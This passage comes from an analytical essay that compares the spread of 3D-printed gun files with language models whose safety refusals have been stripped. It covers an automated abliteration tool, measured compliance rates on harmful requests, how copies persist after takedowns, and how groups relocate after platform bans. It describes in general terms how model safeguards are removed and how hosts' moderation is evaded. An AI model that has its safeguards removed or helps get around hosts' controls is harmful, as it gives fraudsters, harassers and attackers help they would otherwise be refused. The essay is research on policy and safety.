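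New models from the big companies could explain part of the rise too. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that the number of stripped models tended to jump after major open-weight releases. Its data also show growth slowing by the summer of 2025, which Sokhansanj links to a shortage of notable new models to strip. That slowdown makes the tool seem a more likely cause of the November surge, but a proper test, which 10a Labs did not attempt, would compare how quickly producers stripped similar models before and after the tool appeared.

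The tool's users also published more models, averaging 4.6 each, compared with 2.1 for producers who retrained models on data without refusals. Only 48.7 percent stopped after one model, compared with 69 to 75 percent of producers who used fine-tuning methods. The true difference may be larger, because the tool's users had had only a few months to publish again.

10a Labs concludes that the tool increased the number of repeat producers, which seems right, but repeated production isn't the same as iteration. When one command makes a model, making a second takes almost no extra effort. One account used the tool on 72 model families in 79 days. A single person probably couldn't have tested all the resulting models carefully, let alone fixed the bad ones.

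### How well the results work

Researchers have measured how often stripped models still refuse much more thoroughly than how good their answers are.

For the main study, Sokhansanj had collected 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts by September 9, 2025. His collection is broader than the 10a Labs originals because it includes repackaged copies and because his search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", which probably caught some models whose safeguards nobody had removed. He chose 20 modified models from the collection and added five unmodified ones for comparison. He favored the largest and most recent model in each family, so the 20 may be better than models picked at random.

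Sokhansanj had another AI model draft 50 unsafe requests, which he revised by hand. He avoided the standard test sets in case producers had trained on them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports average compliance rates of 19.2 percent for unmodified models and 80.0 percent for stripped ones. The preprint, posted a month before the published article, gave 18.8 and 74.1 percent, and 10a Labs still quotes the 74.1 figure. Both versions support the same conclusion, but their figures shouldn't be mixed.

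The choice of grader can change such figures considerably. Sokhansanj checked five AI graders against his own reading of 300 answers. The worst agreed with him about compliance only 68.3 percent of the time, and the best was GPT-5, which he used for the published results. The comparison group has only five models, so a single model can shift its average. One made by DeepSeek complied with 39 percent of the requests without any stripping, while the other four averaged about 14 percent. The real effect of stripping a well-trained model is therefore probably somewhat larger than the published figures imply.

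Compliance also rose by different amounts for different kinds of request, which the averages don't show. It went from almost nothing to more than 75 percent for harmful instructions, including fraud and phishing, and rose least for requests that invited bias. Alice, a company that sells AI security services, tested six models on blatant requests about terrorism, chemical weapons and phishing, and reported that the stripped versions answered 96 to 100 percent of them. Alice has a commercial interest in alarming results, but its figure is compatible with Sokhansanj's because he tested models of uneven quality on a wider range of subjects.

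How much ability models lose when their safeguards are stripped is less clear. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 2.6 percent of the stripped models' responses were nonsense and another 0.6 percent were errors, while the unmodified models produced neither. Those figures capture only obvious breakdowns. In a finer comparison, an abliterated version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with about 216,000 downloads scored 83.8 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, against 84.4 percent for the original. The drop is small enough to be noise, and the stripped version did slightly better in one group of subjects.

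The same model's score fell further on TruthfulQA, which asks questions whose popular answer is wrong, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. On one version of the test, it fell from 40.3 to 34.5 percent. Perhaps removing refusal also made the model more likely to repeat common misconceptions. One model can't settle that, but the result suggests that a general exam may miss some of the damage. If models that never refuse do repeat more popular errors, that would be a drawback for a would-be criminal, though probably not enough to deter him.

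Users also compare versions, but mostly by swapping impressions. hleszek, jakkos and akersten, three commenters on the programmers' forum Hacker News, disagreed about whether stripping works. One called it a solved problem and said that a stripped version of any new model appears within a few days. Another said that every abliterated model he had tried was worse than the original and still often refused or produced garbage. Both could be reporting honestly. Sokhansanj called the performance of stripped models idiosyncratic, so a user's opinion of them may depend largely on which ones he downloaded.

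### Manuals and automated tools

Automation let less skilled people take part in removing safeguards from models, much as better documentation let them take part in making printed guns. The roughly 415 producers who appeared after November 2025 resemble the people who could follow the Urutau's manual but could not have built a gun from drawings alone.

However, unlike the manual, which helps the person who wants a gun, the tool mainly helps the person who publishes a model. Anyone who wanted a stripped model in early 2025 could already download one. The tool gave that user more models to choose from and a shorter wait after each new release, which is useful but barely changes what an amateur can do. The work of redistributors and registries, which made stripped models easy to run, may be the closer counterpart to the gun manual.

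A gun manual also leaves the work to the reader, who can misunderstand a step, buy the wrong material or lose patience, and each attempt takes time. The tool does the work itself, so later users need no more skill or persistence than the first. This is why a tool can nearly quadruple output within months, while even an excellent gun manual helps only people willing to spend days in a workshop.

When a printed gun jams or breaks, the tester knows at once and may get hurt, so he has a strong reason to report the fault. A model's refusals are just as obvious, and a producer can count them automatically. The company Venice.ai, for example, advertises a refusal rate of 2.2 percent for the stripped model it commissioned. But a wrong answer looks much like a right one to somebody who doesn't know the subject, and a volunteer could check many harmful instructions only by carrying them out. Volunteers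 will therefore probably get very good at removing refusals but remain poor judges of how useful the resulting models are to a criminal.

Printed-gun designers can build on earlier designs. The Urutau draws on the FGC-9, which drew on Derwood's gun, so a fault that one designer fixes can stay fixed in the next design. Producers of stripped models start again whenever a company releases a better model, so they mostly carry forward their method, and more than half of new production now depends on one piece of software. Merges, which blend existing models, are a partial exception. The most compliant model in Sokhansanj's test was a merge that included another stripped model from the same test, and it refused less often than that model did.

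That dependence could be a weakness. Someone who has built several guns knows enough to adapt when a part becomes unavailable, but a producer who knows only one command can't do much if a company changes how it trains refusal and the command stops working. akersten says developers already train models to resist abliteration by spreading refusal more widely through the weights. If so, hundreds of new producers would have to wait for the tool's developer, or someone equally skilled, to find a workaround. How long that would take is unknown, but once one person succeeds, all of them can start again.

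## Persistence of copies after removal

If the automated tool stopped working tomorrow, the models from which people have already used it to remove safeguards would still be on the internet. A file persists if it remains available after its first publisher or host removes it, and one working copy that the public can reach is enough. A persistent file can still be hard to find because nobody links to it, hard to run because it needs a machine that few people own, or out of date. A takedown may therefore achieve something even if copies remain, and people who say that takedowns of gun files "failed" often don't specify which goal they failed to meet.

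### The Liberator takedown

Defense Distributed published the Liberator files in early May 2013, listing them on DEFCAD and storing them with Mega, a commercial file host. In a letter dated May 8, which NBR's *Mega deletes 3D printer gun file* (2013) printed in full, the State Department told the group to take down ten designs, including the Liberator, a silencer adapter and an anti-tank warhead, while officials decided whether export rules covered them. The group complied the next day, although it had promised "no takedowns, ever" two months earlier, as Dezeen's *US government blocks downloads of 3D-printed gun* pointed out.

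The usual figure for downloads before the takedown is 100,000 in two days. WUKY's *After 100,000+ Downloads, Group With 3-D Gun Plans Goes Dark* (2013) says its writer was reading a Forbes story with that number in the headline when DEFCAD announced the takedown, so the resulting publicity can't have inflated the figure. But nobody outside Defense Distributed seems to have counted the downloads. Reason's *3-D Printed Gun's Blueprints Downloaded 100,000 Times Already* quotes the Forbes passage, which attributes the number to a member of the group. The exact number hardly matters for persistence, because even a tenth of the claimed figure, 10,000 private copies, would have been more than enough to keep the files in circulation.

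The file was already circulating before the government ordered its removal. Forbes, in a passage reproduced in Business Insider's *There's Potentially 100,000 People Now Printing Out Their Own Handguns*, had by then reported that it was among the most popular in its category on the Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site. The order therefore came too late to prevent copying, and it may have increased demand. In the BBC's *US government orders removal of Defcad 3D-gun designs*, Wilson said he was watching the Pirate Bay's download count go up and up. Later accounts tend to get this sequence wrong. All3DP has the files reaching BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file to one another, within hours after the order, and Fortune (2018) likewise describes other sites stepping in once Wilson had stopped publishing.

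Mega deleted its own copy within a week. The company encrypts what it stores, so its staff cannot normally read customers' files. Its chief executive told NBR that it had found this one only because somebody had published both the link and the decryption key. Keeping a copy secret makes it safer from deletion, but strangers can't use a file unless someone tells them where it is, and the host can read the same announcement.

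In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted that third-party sites were still sharing everything the group had withdrawn three years earlier. The court took its facts largely from the lower court and the parties' briefs, and Defense Distributed had an interest in saying the files were still available, since it argued that restricting them was therefore absurd. The majority drew the opposite conclusion. It refused to let the group publish new files while the case went on, because those files "would remain online essentially forever" even if the group eventually lost. The dissenting judge replied that the wide availability of such files showed there was no immediate danger. The majority had the better argument about files that nobody had yet released, because persistence is a reason to act before publication, even though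 it makes acting afterwards look rather pointless.

The takedown largely stopped one publisher from releasing new files for a time. According to the Fifth Circuit, Defense Distributed had posted none since the letter, except some that the government said it didn't regulate. New designs kept appearing because other designers were still working, not because the Liberator was easy to copy.

### Copies made in advance

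When a judge blocked Wilson from resuming publication in the summer of 2018, activists spread the files across file-sharing services and posted the links on Twitter and Facebook. One site reported more than 100,000 hits and nearly 1.5 terabytes of downloads by 6 a.m. on the day Wilson had planned to resume, according to *Judge's order backfires as activists rush to share 3D gun designs*, a Washington Times article that the advocacy group Firearms Policy Coalition republished under that title. The figures are the site's own, and one visitor can account for many hits because each request to the web server counts as one.

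Later groups made their copies before anyone ordered a takedown. The Trace (2021) found that Deterrence Dispensed and Are We Cool Yet? kept all their finished designs on a file-hosting service that refused to moderate content. DEFCAD, which also refused, hosted designs as well. Members advertised the files on mainstream sites such as Twitter, where deleting a post removed only a link that anybody could post again. Finished designs were therefore not at risk when the chat service Keybase announced that it would ban weapons content, but the groups stood to lose the shared storage where members worked on unfinished designs and could check that nobody had tampered with a file.

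Some designers count permanence among their aims. Ivan the Troll named an ammunition magazine after Senator Menendez, who had pressed companies to close the designer's accounts, and said it "will exist as long as the internet does" (GNET, 2024).

A mainstream host that wants to stay free of gun files has to keep removing them. Thingiverse, a library of printable designs, took down designs for semi-automatic rifle parts after the Newtown school shooting of December 2012, according to Macpherson's *Blueprints for 3D handgun take refuge in Pirate Bay* (2013). More than a decade later, Manhattan prosecutors found hundreds of gun-related files there, as 3D Printing Industry's *Platform Tightens Controls Amid Regulatory Pressure Over 3D Printed Firearm Files* reports. Some may have been old designs that users had uploaded again, and others new ones that nobody had caught.

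### Compressed copies of stripped models

Few people who strip safeguards from models seem to plan for takedowns, but redistributors create spare copies anyway when they compress the models to run on home computers. 10a Labs used an automated process to sort Hugging Face repositories and counted 8,164 compressed copies of 3,471 originals, or 2.4 per original. The firm concludes that deleting an original does not meaningfully reduce the model's availability, because copies remain in other accounts, in other formats and on registries such as Ollama.

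10a Labs did not track what happened after originals were deleted. It inferred that copies would remain from how many existed. That inference is safe for popular models. One producer's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies made by other people, an average of more than nine each. The average for all other producers is about 1.9, so many originals could have no copy at all, and 10a Labs doesn't report how many do. But some redistributors work from users' requests, so the models without copies are probably ones that few people wanted.

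The three largest redistributors made 52 percent of the copies. The largest made 36 percent, the second 11 percent and the third 4 percent, which don't add up exactly because of rounding. The third describes itself as part of the largest one's team, so two operations may have made more than half of the copies.

The disappearance of the second-largest account, with its 936 copies, could have been a natural experiment in whether copies persist after removal, but nobody recorded the result. 10a Labs writes that the 936 continue to exist as downstream copies, but has no recount to support this. To check, someone would have to list the models behind those copies and look for each one elsewhere.

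Most of the models that the vanished account hosted are probably still available elsewhere. Closing a redistributor's account doesn't remove the producers' originals, and anyone with the right software can compress those again. The stripped model that Venice.ai commissioned had 73 copies from several redistributors, including the vanished account and the largest redistributor, so losing one account would hardly have affected its availability. But if the producer of an obscure model had also deleted the original, the vanished account may have held the last public copy.

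### Models that a host or publisher did remove

A clearer case came in April 2024, when Microsoft released a language model called WizardLM 2 and withdrew it within hours because it had forgotten a required test for toxic output. No organized group was waiting to copy the model, but 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face.

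The largest test so far involved image models. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the model-sharing platform Civitai announced that it would ban models made to imitate real people. Users had mostly used these models to make sexual images of women without their consent. Because Civitai gave notice, users had time to organize an archive. Two researchers at the University of Zurich had a list of at least 50,000 deleted models, which 404 Media used to find copies for its article *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. By July, more than 5,000 were on Hugging Face.

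After about two months of organized work, hundreds of volunteers had uploaded copies of roughly one in ten of the removed models. The share that survived must be somewhat higher, because the volunteers were still uploading and some copies were surely elsewhere. Still, this counts against the common view that nothing ever leaves the internet. Presumably people saved only the models they liked.

Two other studies show that many models remain available after one platform deletes them, but they don't measure what share of deleted models survives. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined models that users of the message board 4chan shared for making fake nudes. Nearly all the links led to a single archive, and the original host had deleted 63.0 percent of the archived models at least once. Of the image models that *Monet* (2026) identified in an archive, Civitai had removed 997 (12 percent)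 that anyone could still download. Both studies started from an archive, so they missed any model that had disappeared completely, and their percentages would be the same however many such models there were.

The volunteers also gave the re-uploaded models names such as "Test model," which avoids the problem that had exposed the Liberator file on Mega. A search of Hugging Face for an actress's name therefore finds nothing. A separate website serves as an index, matching each model's old name to its new location. *Monet* notes that Hugging Face relies heavily on reports from users, who are unlikely to report a file if they can't tell what it is. But the files are also almost impossible to find without the index. If it closed and nobody rebuilt it, thousands of models would persist but be of little use to anyone who didn't already have the links. Stripped language models aren't hidden in this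 way, because their names are searchable.

### The chance that one copy survives

Suppose a host or a government tries to remove every public copy of a file, and each of the *n* copies has the same probability *p* of being found and deleted, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are deleted is *pⁿ*, so the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *pⁿ*. The table uses *p* = 0.9.

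| Number of copies | Chance that one survives if each is in a separate account | Chance if all are in one account that the host deletes with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 22 | 90% | 10% |

If the probability *p* of each copy being removed is 0.9, three copies give a model only about a one-in-four chance of surviving, and the average stripped model has fewer than three. But 0.9 is an invented figure, and Hugging Face's record suggests a much lower one. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) criticizes the company for removing models slowly and incompletely. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, its reporters sent the company the addresses of models that broke the company's rules, and the company deleted only some of them. If *p* is 0.5, the chance that at least one of three copies survives is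 88 percent.

The probability of removal also differs between hosts, and one uncooperative host can do more to keep a file available than many ordinary ones. If ten copies each have a 90 percent chance of being removed, the chance that at least one survives is 65 percent. If one of the ten is instead on a host that removes only one file in ten, that chance rises to 96 percent. It therefore made sense for gun designers to keep their finished files on a service that refused to moderate, even though they could have put many more copies on mainstream sites.

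The right-hand column of the table shows what happens when the copies are not independent. If ten copies sit in one account and the host closes it, all ten disappear, so they are no safer than a single copy. Real cases usually fall in between. If six of the ten copies are in one account and the other four are in separate accounts, they are effectively five targets, and the chance that at least one copy survives is 41 percent.

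Copies of models do cluster like this. *Monet* traced 3,820 archived image-model files on Hugging Face to only 424 accounts, an average of about nine each, and Transformer found that just a few accounts had uploaded much of the celebrity material. This clustering helps with removal mainly when the host closes accounts, because each closure removes many copies at once. After Transformer complained, Hugging Face deleted individual files but left the accounts open. Under that approach, the copies are more or less separate targets, however few people own them.

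A host's decision can affect every account at once. Suppose all ten copies are on one host, and there is an even chance that it will adopt a policy that removes all such models. The chance that at least one copy survives falls from 65 to 33 percent, and adding more copies on that host could not raise it above 50 percent. The policy need not be about safety. In a discussion thread on Hugging Face, one user worried that a limit on free storage would force the removal of most fine-tuned and compressed versions of large models. Copies on Ollama or a private server would not be affected, so the number of separate hosts probably matters more for persistence than the number of copies.

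The formula understates long-run persistence because it leaves out private copies. It gives the odds that a file survives one round of removals, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it again later, as happened with WizardLM 2. Removal can also prompt new copies, as it seems to have done in 2018. Re-uploading and new copying both require someone who still wants the file to be available, and interest in most files fades.

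### Files that survive but go out of date

The Liberator is the best-known gun whose files have persisted, but it is close to useless as a weapon. Police in New South Wales built some in 2013 and told The Standard (*Thousands of Aussies download instructions on how to make a 3D gun*) that printing took 36 hours on a cheap machine, technical experts had trouble following the instructions, and the gun cracked open when they fired it. Popular Science's *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren't Free Speech, Court Rules* says it is not "by any metric, a good gun." If designers had stopped work in 2013, the files' survival would have been a mostly symbolic victory. It became a practical problem because they went on to produce better guns, whose files also persisted.

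A file can survive with no upkeep, but it goes out of date unless people keep working on it. This matters more for language models than for guns, because models go out of date much faster. Microsoft presented WizardLM 2 as one of the most powerful open models of its day. Copies of it probably still exist, but hardly anybody would now choose it for demanding work. By the strict definition, Microsoft's withdrawal failed completely, but in practice the failure mattered for perhaps a year, until better open models were widely available.

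Old models may still matter after newer ones are released, because people don't always switch. 10a Labs found that one family of stripped models powers 30 percent of the 1,643 applications it identified, mainly because Ollama offers it ready to run. The family includes recent models, so the figure doesn't measure the use of old ones. But one developer built both a hacking assistant and a malware generator on a member of the family derived from Mixtral, which Mistral released in 2023. The applications are code repositories, and some may have no users. Even so, they suggest that convenience can keep a model in use after better ones have appeared.

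An old model remains just as useful for a task that never gets harder, such as explaining a known chemical process. If volunteers remove the safeguards from a future open-weight model that gives real help with a weapon, the copies will stay dangerous even if nobody updates them and later models are more capable. Deleting most of the copies would make the model harder to get for a while, but anyone who kept a private copy could put it back online.

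## Displacement of groups after platform bans

Instead of removing files, a platform can also close people's accounts or the group they work in. Displacement is the group's move to other platforms after such a ban. A group can lose most of its members in the move, so the move alone doesn't prove that the ban failed, though critics of bans often treat it as proof.

To judge whether a ban worked, researchers would need to count how many members moved, how many newcomers still arrived, and how active the group was afterwards. Any of these counts can mislead on its own. A group may lose four-fifths of its members with little effect if those people never took part, and it may still decline after keeping all its regulars if nobody new can find it. Nobody has published all three counts for a printed-gun group.

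### The removal from Keybase

Deterrence Dispensed came to Keybase because of earlier bans. Twitter and YouTube closed its accounts in late May 2019, and in July Reddit shut a printed-gun channel with over 4,000 users. Ivan the Troll told users to regroup on Keybase and wrote, "Filling me with spite only makes me work harder." The Trace (2019) found just over 500 members there two weeks later. Even if all of them came from the Reddit channel, only about one user in eight had moved. Ivan also tried Tumblr, but The Trace reported that everything he had posted there was gone within a month.

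Those first two weeks were a very poor guide to the bans' effect. By January 2021 the Keybase group had nearly 27,000 members. Newcomers could still find it, partly because the mainstream sites had removed the group's main accounts but not the many individual accounts that posted links. When The Trace reported a handful of such posts in 2019, the sites removed none of them within six days.

The video-conferencing company Zoom bought Keybase in the summer of 2020, and Keybase banned weapons content that December. On January 20, 2021, before Keybase enforced the ban, Deterrence Dispensed moved to a chat server that it ran itself and deleted its old chats. By early February, fewer than a fifth of its members had followed, according to The Trace. A member who wrote for The Truth About Guns complained that Keybase had promised to let the group leave a page saying where it had gone, then deleted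 that page along with everything else. Regular members would have little trouble without the page, but someone who visited twice a year might never find the group again.

In GunsAmerica's *Big Tech Moves to De-Platform 3D Printer Gun Groups… Again* (2021), Ivan said the group had lost many inactive users but now had more active users than before. He also denied that Keybase's file storage had been essential.

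The independent evidence supports only part of this. GunsAmerica reported that the new chat room had about 5,800 members, or 21 percent of the old total of 27,000, so both sides agree that most people didn't move. Many of those who didn't were probably inactive, since about 11,000 of the old members had joined in the three months before the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, some surely out of passing curiosity. But even if none of those 11,000 moved, roughly 10,000 longer-standing members didn't move either. No outsider seems to have tested the claim about active users by counting messages before and after, and the group had deleted the chats needed for a count.

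Volunteers continued the design work after the move, testing the Urutau in Deterrence Dispensed's chat rooms, which suggests that Ivan was right about the file storage. Recruitment seems to have suffered more. The network had just over 18,000 users in 2023, about a third fewer than at its Keybase peak, although the two figures may count members differently.

### Gun groups that stay on mainstream sites

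Other groups stayed on the big platforms or returned to them. In October 2025 Forbes reported, in an article that Bearing Arms' *Forbes Peers Inside Social Media Groups for 3D Printing Guns, and Freaks* quotes at length, that tens of thousands of people belonged to private printed-gun groups on Facebook, Discord and similar sites. One Facebook group had over 60,000 members, even though Facebook, Discord and Reddit all prohibit weapons sales and moderators often ban groups for posts that arrange sales or that they mistake for sales. Federal agents have also seized the chats of at least one group.

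The threat of a ban seems to change how some groups behave. One group with more than 20,000 followers across Facebook and Discord requires members to obey the law and turns away designers who don't know the federal rules, according to the Forbes report quoted in Shooting News Weekly's *Pro Tip*. It is arguably better for a group to police its members to keep its page than to move to a private server, where it has no host's rules to follow. But the group's rules may be partly for show, and Forbes had to rely on the organizers' account of them.

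Printed guns now have a far larger audience on Reddit than they had in the channel the company shut in 2019. RTI, an American research institute, counted subscribers to four gun-building forums there in 2024. The largest, which is about printed guns, had 107,000. The others had 40,000, 31,000 and 5,500, and all four had grown since 2021. These figures overstate the number of active people, because they include subscribers who never returned, and many people presumably belong to more than one forum. Even so, a beginner can learn about printed guns without finding a private chat server. The largest forum describes itself as a place to help new users, including with where to find files.

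The Keybase ban closed one meeting place while much larger ones stayed open, so it did not test what happens when newcomers have nowhere obvious to go.

### Two communities measured before and after a ban

The best available comparison is a study of two Reddit communities unrelated to guns. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examines what happened when r/The_Donald and r/Incels moved to their own websites. r/The_Donald was a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and Reddit closed it to most posting in February 2020. r/Incels was a forum for men who blame their looks for their lack of a partner, and Reddit banned it in November 2017. The researchers collected posts from the 120 days before and the 120 days after each of these measures.

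For each daily figure, they fitted one straight line to the period before the ban and another to the period after, leaving out the 15 days on either side of the ban. If *t* is the number of days since the ban, the first line is *a* + *bt* and the second is (*a* + *c*) + (*b* + *d*)*t*. The table shows *c*, the sudden change on the day of the ban, and its size as a share of the average before the ban.

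| Daily figure | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | −78 (30%) | −215 (150%) |
| Active users | −4,774 (65%) | −777 (116%) |
| Posts | −14,416 (55%) | −2,651 (73%) |
| Posts per active user | +1.1 (31%) | +7.4 (123%) |

The fall can exceed 100 percent because it is measured against the average for r/Incels, which had been growing quickly and was well above that average by the day of the ban.

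Total posting changed much less. Over the full 120 days, r/The_Donald's members wrote about 10 percent fewer posts and comments on the new site than they had on Reddit, and the Incels wrote about 15 percent more. Posting on the Trump site rose again in the spring of 2020, perhaps because of the protests after the killing of George Floyd. Both communities produced these totals with far fewer accounts. The new Trump site had 48 percent as many posting accounts as the old forum, and the new Incels site had only 13 percent as many.

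To test whether the bans had provoked those people into posting more, the researchers matched accounts that used the same name on both sites. These users had already been unusually active on Reddit. After the move, a typical matched user posted about 43 percent less in the Trump community and 31 percent less among the Incels. The average number of posts per person rose mainly because the quiet members had left. The most active quarter cut their posting by about three-quarters, though some of that drop would have happened anyway, since people selected for an unusually busy period tend to be less busy afterwards.

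The 21 percent that Deterrence Dispensed kept is unremarkable by this standard, since it falls between the figures for the two communities in the study. The comparison is probably unfair to the gun group, because Keybase counted everyone who had joined, while the study counted only people who posted. Ivan may well have noticed that the average member was more active after the move. If his stronger claim that the number of active users rose is also true, his group was an exception, because that number fell in both communities.

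Preparation may explain some of the difference between the two communities. The Trump forum's moderators built a backup site in 2019, after Reddit first restricted the forum, and advertised it there for months. The Incels had two weeks between the first restriction and the ban, and the founder of their new site says he created it when the ban came. Two cases are too few to prove this, and preparation evidently doesn't always keep a group together, since Deterrence Dispensed also had warning and still lost most of its members.

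### What model hosts allow and remove

Makers of stripped models haven't yet faced a general ban. Hugging Face has had a detailed content policy since at least June 2023, when it published an updated version (*Announcing our new Community Policy*, 2023). The policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. As Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, removing a model's safeguards doesn't in itself break that rule, because the rule depends on what the maker designed the model to do. Gorwa and Veale (2023) foresaw this difficulty in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*. A model can contain forbidden material and also be an open-ended tool, so rules written for posts and pictures don't fit it well.

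Hugging Face's terms already contain the wording it would need to go further. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, quotes a clause that it labels as being for Australian users. The clause requires users to take "appropriate steps" before uploading to minimize the risk that a model could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Read literally, this is hard to reconcile with removing a model's refusals and publishing the result. Another clause, quoted by ConductAtlas (2026), lets the company moderate more kinds of content as machine learning advances.

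The company has used these powers sparingly. In early October 2026 it took down one stripped model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks. It left up the maker's other stripped models and similarly marketed models by other people, and didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. In July it had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as stripped. Enforcement against sexual deepfakes, which the policy covers more plainly, is also weak. The research group AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on the site and got fake nudes from seven without bypassing any safeguards, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026).

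GitHub bars projects that promote the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material, violent extremist content or sexual images of people without their consent. It judges each project in context, including its documentation and marketing. The policy doesn't list removing a model's refusals, so a general tool for doing this can probably stay on the site as long as its maker doesn't advertise it for one of those three uses.

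Makers can easily satisfy rules that depend on marketing by changing the marketing. If a site removes a model labeled for attacks, its maker can upload the next one as "unrestricted". This would be displacement between labels on the same site, and the maker would lose only the customers who search for the more alarming word.

### Preparations for a ban

WYSU reported that the developer of a widely used tool for removing models' safeguards is already working to keep it publicly available if hosts take down the modified models. He objects to a few companies deciding what models may output. The report gives no details of his preparations, so their progress is hard to judge, but the aim is realistic because a program is small and easy to host. If the tool stayed available, people could use it to remove safeguards from models at home.

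The models themselves would be harder to move to a new host. Deterrence Dispensed could run its own chat server because text takes up very little space. A model compressed to four gigabytes and downloaded a million times means sending four million gigabytes, and somebody has to pay for that unless users send the files to each other. A volunteer site would also lack Hugging Face's audience. When Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for about $12.9 billion, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, said that more than 18 million people used it to share over 3 million models. The 6,500 stripped models would be about 0.2 percent of that collection, so Nvidia could remove them and keep nearly all of it. Huang promised to keep the platform open to models from every builder but did not mention stripped ones.

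The nearest precedent is Civitai's ban on models of real people. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 404 Media welcomed the ban as a serious setback for makers of sexual deepfakes. Civitai's users could re-upload models to a larger host, Hugging Face, but people banned from Hugging Face would have to move to a smaller one. Nobody counted how many of Civitai's users found the new copies, so even this case can't show how many newcomers a model host's ban turns away.

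### Newcomers and committed members

Bans seem to work mainly on people who aren't very committed. Whether that helps depends on who does the harm.

For ordinary gun crime, losing newcomers probably matters more than losing committed members. Working designs with good manuals already exist, so the number of printed guns depends largely on how many people hear about them and get help with a first build. A ban that turned away casual visitors would reduce that number even if every designer stayed. The large forums still open on Reddit and Facebook therefore offset much of the benefit the Keybase ban might have had. Developing better guns depends more on the committed members, and a few dozen designers and testers can do that work on a private server.

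Terrorism is harder to affect with a ban, because a single determined person is enough. The Swede arrested with a trial version of the Urutau would not have lost interest because a chat room moved. A ban may also leave such people in worse company. In the Trump community, the toxic share of posts about its usual enemies rose by about 42 percent immediately after the move and then declined, while the Incels showed no significant change. A gun group that loses its casual hobbyists might likewise lose some of the members most likely to object to a would-be attacker, although nobody has tested this.

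With stripped models, newcomers matter most for fraud, harassment and sexual deepfakes, which many people commit with little skill and become more common when the tools are convenient. The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this differed from offering the results to everyone. A ban on the main host would mostly affect people who would use a stripped model if a search turned one up but wouldn't look for a new site. It would do much less against a capable hacking gang or someone seeking help with a biological weapon.

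Driving out committed producers would be useful only if nearly all of them stopped. If the busiest accounts left, users would have noticeably fewer modified models to choose from. But they need only one good version of each new model with the safeguards removed, and a single remaining producer could supply that with an automated tool.

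## How the groups justify what they publish

People who keep doing unpaid work after a ban usually believe it is worth doing. Legitimacy here means acceptance of a group's work by its own members, the wider public or the law. If members stop believing in the work, the group loses its volunteers. Public acceptance brings newcomers and makes companies more willing to host or sell what the group publishes. Legal acceptance keeps members out of prison.

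A group can have legal permission, its members' admiration or public approval without having all three. Duygu built his gun in Germany, where the law forbade it, but his network admired him for building it. An American may lawfully publish a gun file, but that doesn't mean the public approves of it.

### The right to bear arms and the pleasure of making guns

The printed-gun movement's central claim is that people have a human right to own weapons, both to defend themselves and to guard against tyranny. Basra traces this claim to the culture around the American Second Amendment, which the designers say in their manuals they want to extend to everyone. The Urutau's manual is addressed to readers whose governments restrict guns and contains a promise "to return your right to you," according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *The Growing Threat of 3D-Printed Firearms in Far Right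 Networks*.

The movement's best evidence comes from Myanmar, where rebels against the 2021 military coup used the FGC-9. Reason cites a report that they trained with printed guns and used them to ambush soldiers and seize better weapons. A designer who vetted every recipient would probably never have reached those rebels. But the designers claim the same right for people in Germany and Britain. Voters there can remove the government and presumably support many of the gun laws, so someone who prints a gun overrides their decision as well as the state's.

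Anyone who wants the file can get it, whatever they intend to do with it. Duygu accepted this drawback for the sake of liberty and said of criminals, "If they have bad intentions, my design won't stop them." That is true, but the objection is that his design might help them.

Many members care more about the craft than about tyranny. They like solving mechanical problems or making a gun that looks good, and the game *Cyberpunk 2077* influenced several of them, including Duygu. People who enjoy building guns legally hardly need a political theory to defend the hobby. Enjoyment is a weaker defense of publishing the files, because a hobbyist can build a gun without giving the design to strangers, though for many people sharing is a large part of the enjoyment.

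According to Reason, US federal law lets people build guns for their own use, but 16 states regulate homemade guns, and a builder in one of them could face up to 10 years in prison.

Printed guns were legal under federal law before ordinary gun owners accepted them. Zack Clark of the National Association for Gun Rights told Reason that designers now present at gun shows, where nobody was interested three or four years earlier. Alex Holladay, who reviews printed designs and is affiliated with the Gatalog, has noticed a surge of left-wing newcomers. Both men are insiders giving their impressions, so their remarks are weak evidence about the public.

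Cody Wilson, who founded the printed-gun movement, said he had predicted for years that a prominent shooting with a printed gun would turn politics against it. Prosecutors accuse Luigi Mangione of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, allegedly with a printed gun, but Wilson thinks the political reaction never came. This is a reason to doubt that the first serious crime committed with an open-weight model would almost automatically bring a ban, though one killing is a much smaller shock than some of the crimes people fear from AI.

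### JStark1809's reputation and messages

Duygu took the name JStark1809 from John Stark, a general in the American Revolution, and borrowed Stark's slogan, "live free or die." He appeared on video in a black mask and sunglasses and said his group disliked racists and xenophobes. After he died, his admirers treated him as a martyr. One member said in the group's chat that Duygu had become "a Batman like figure" who helped him recruit new people. The mask made this easier because admirers could imagine anyone behind it.

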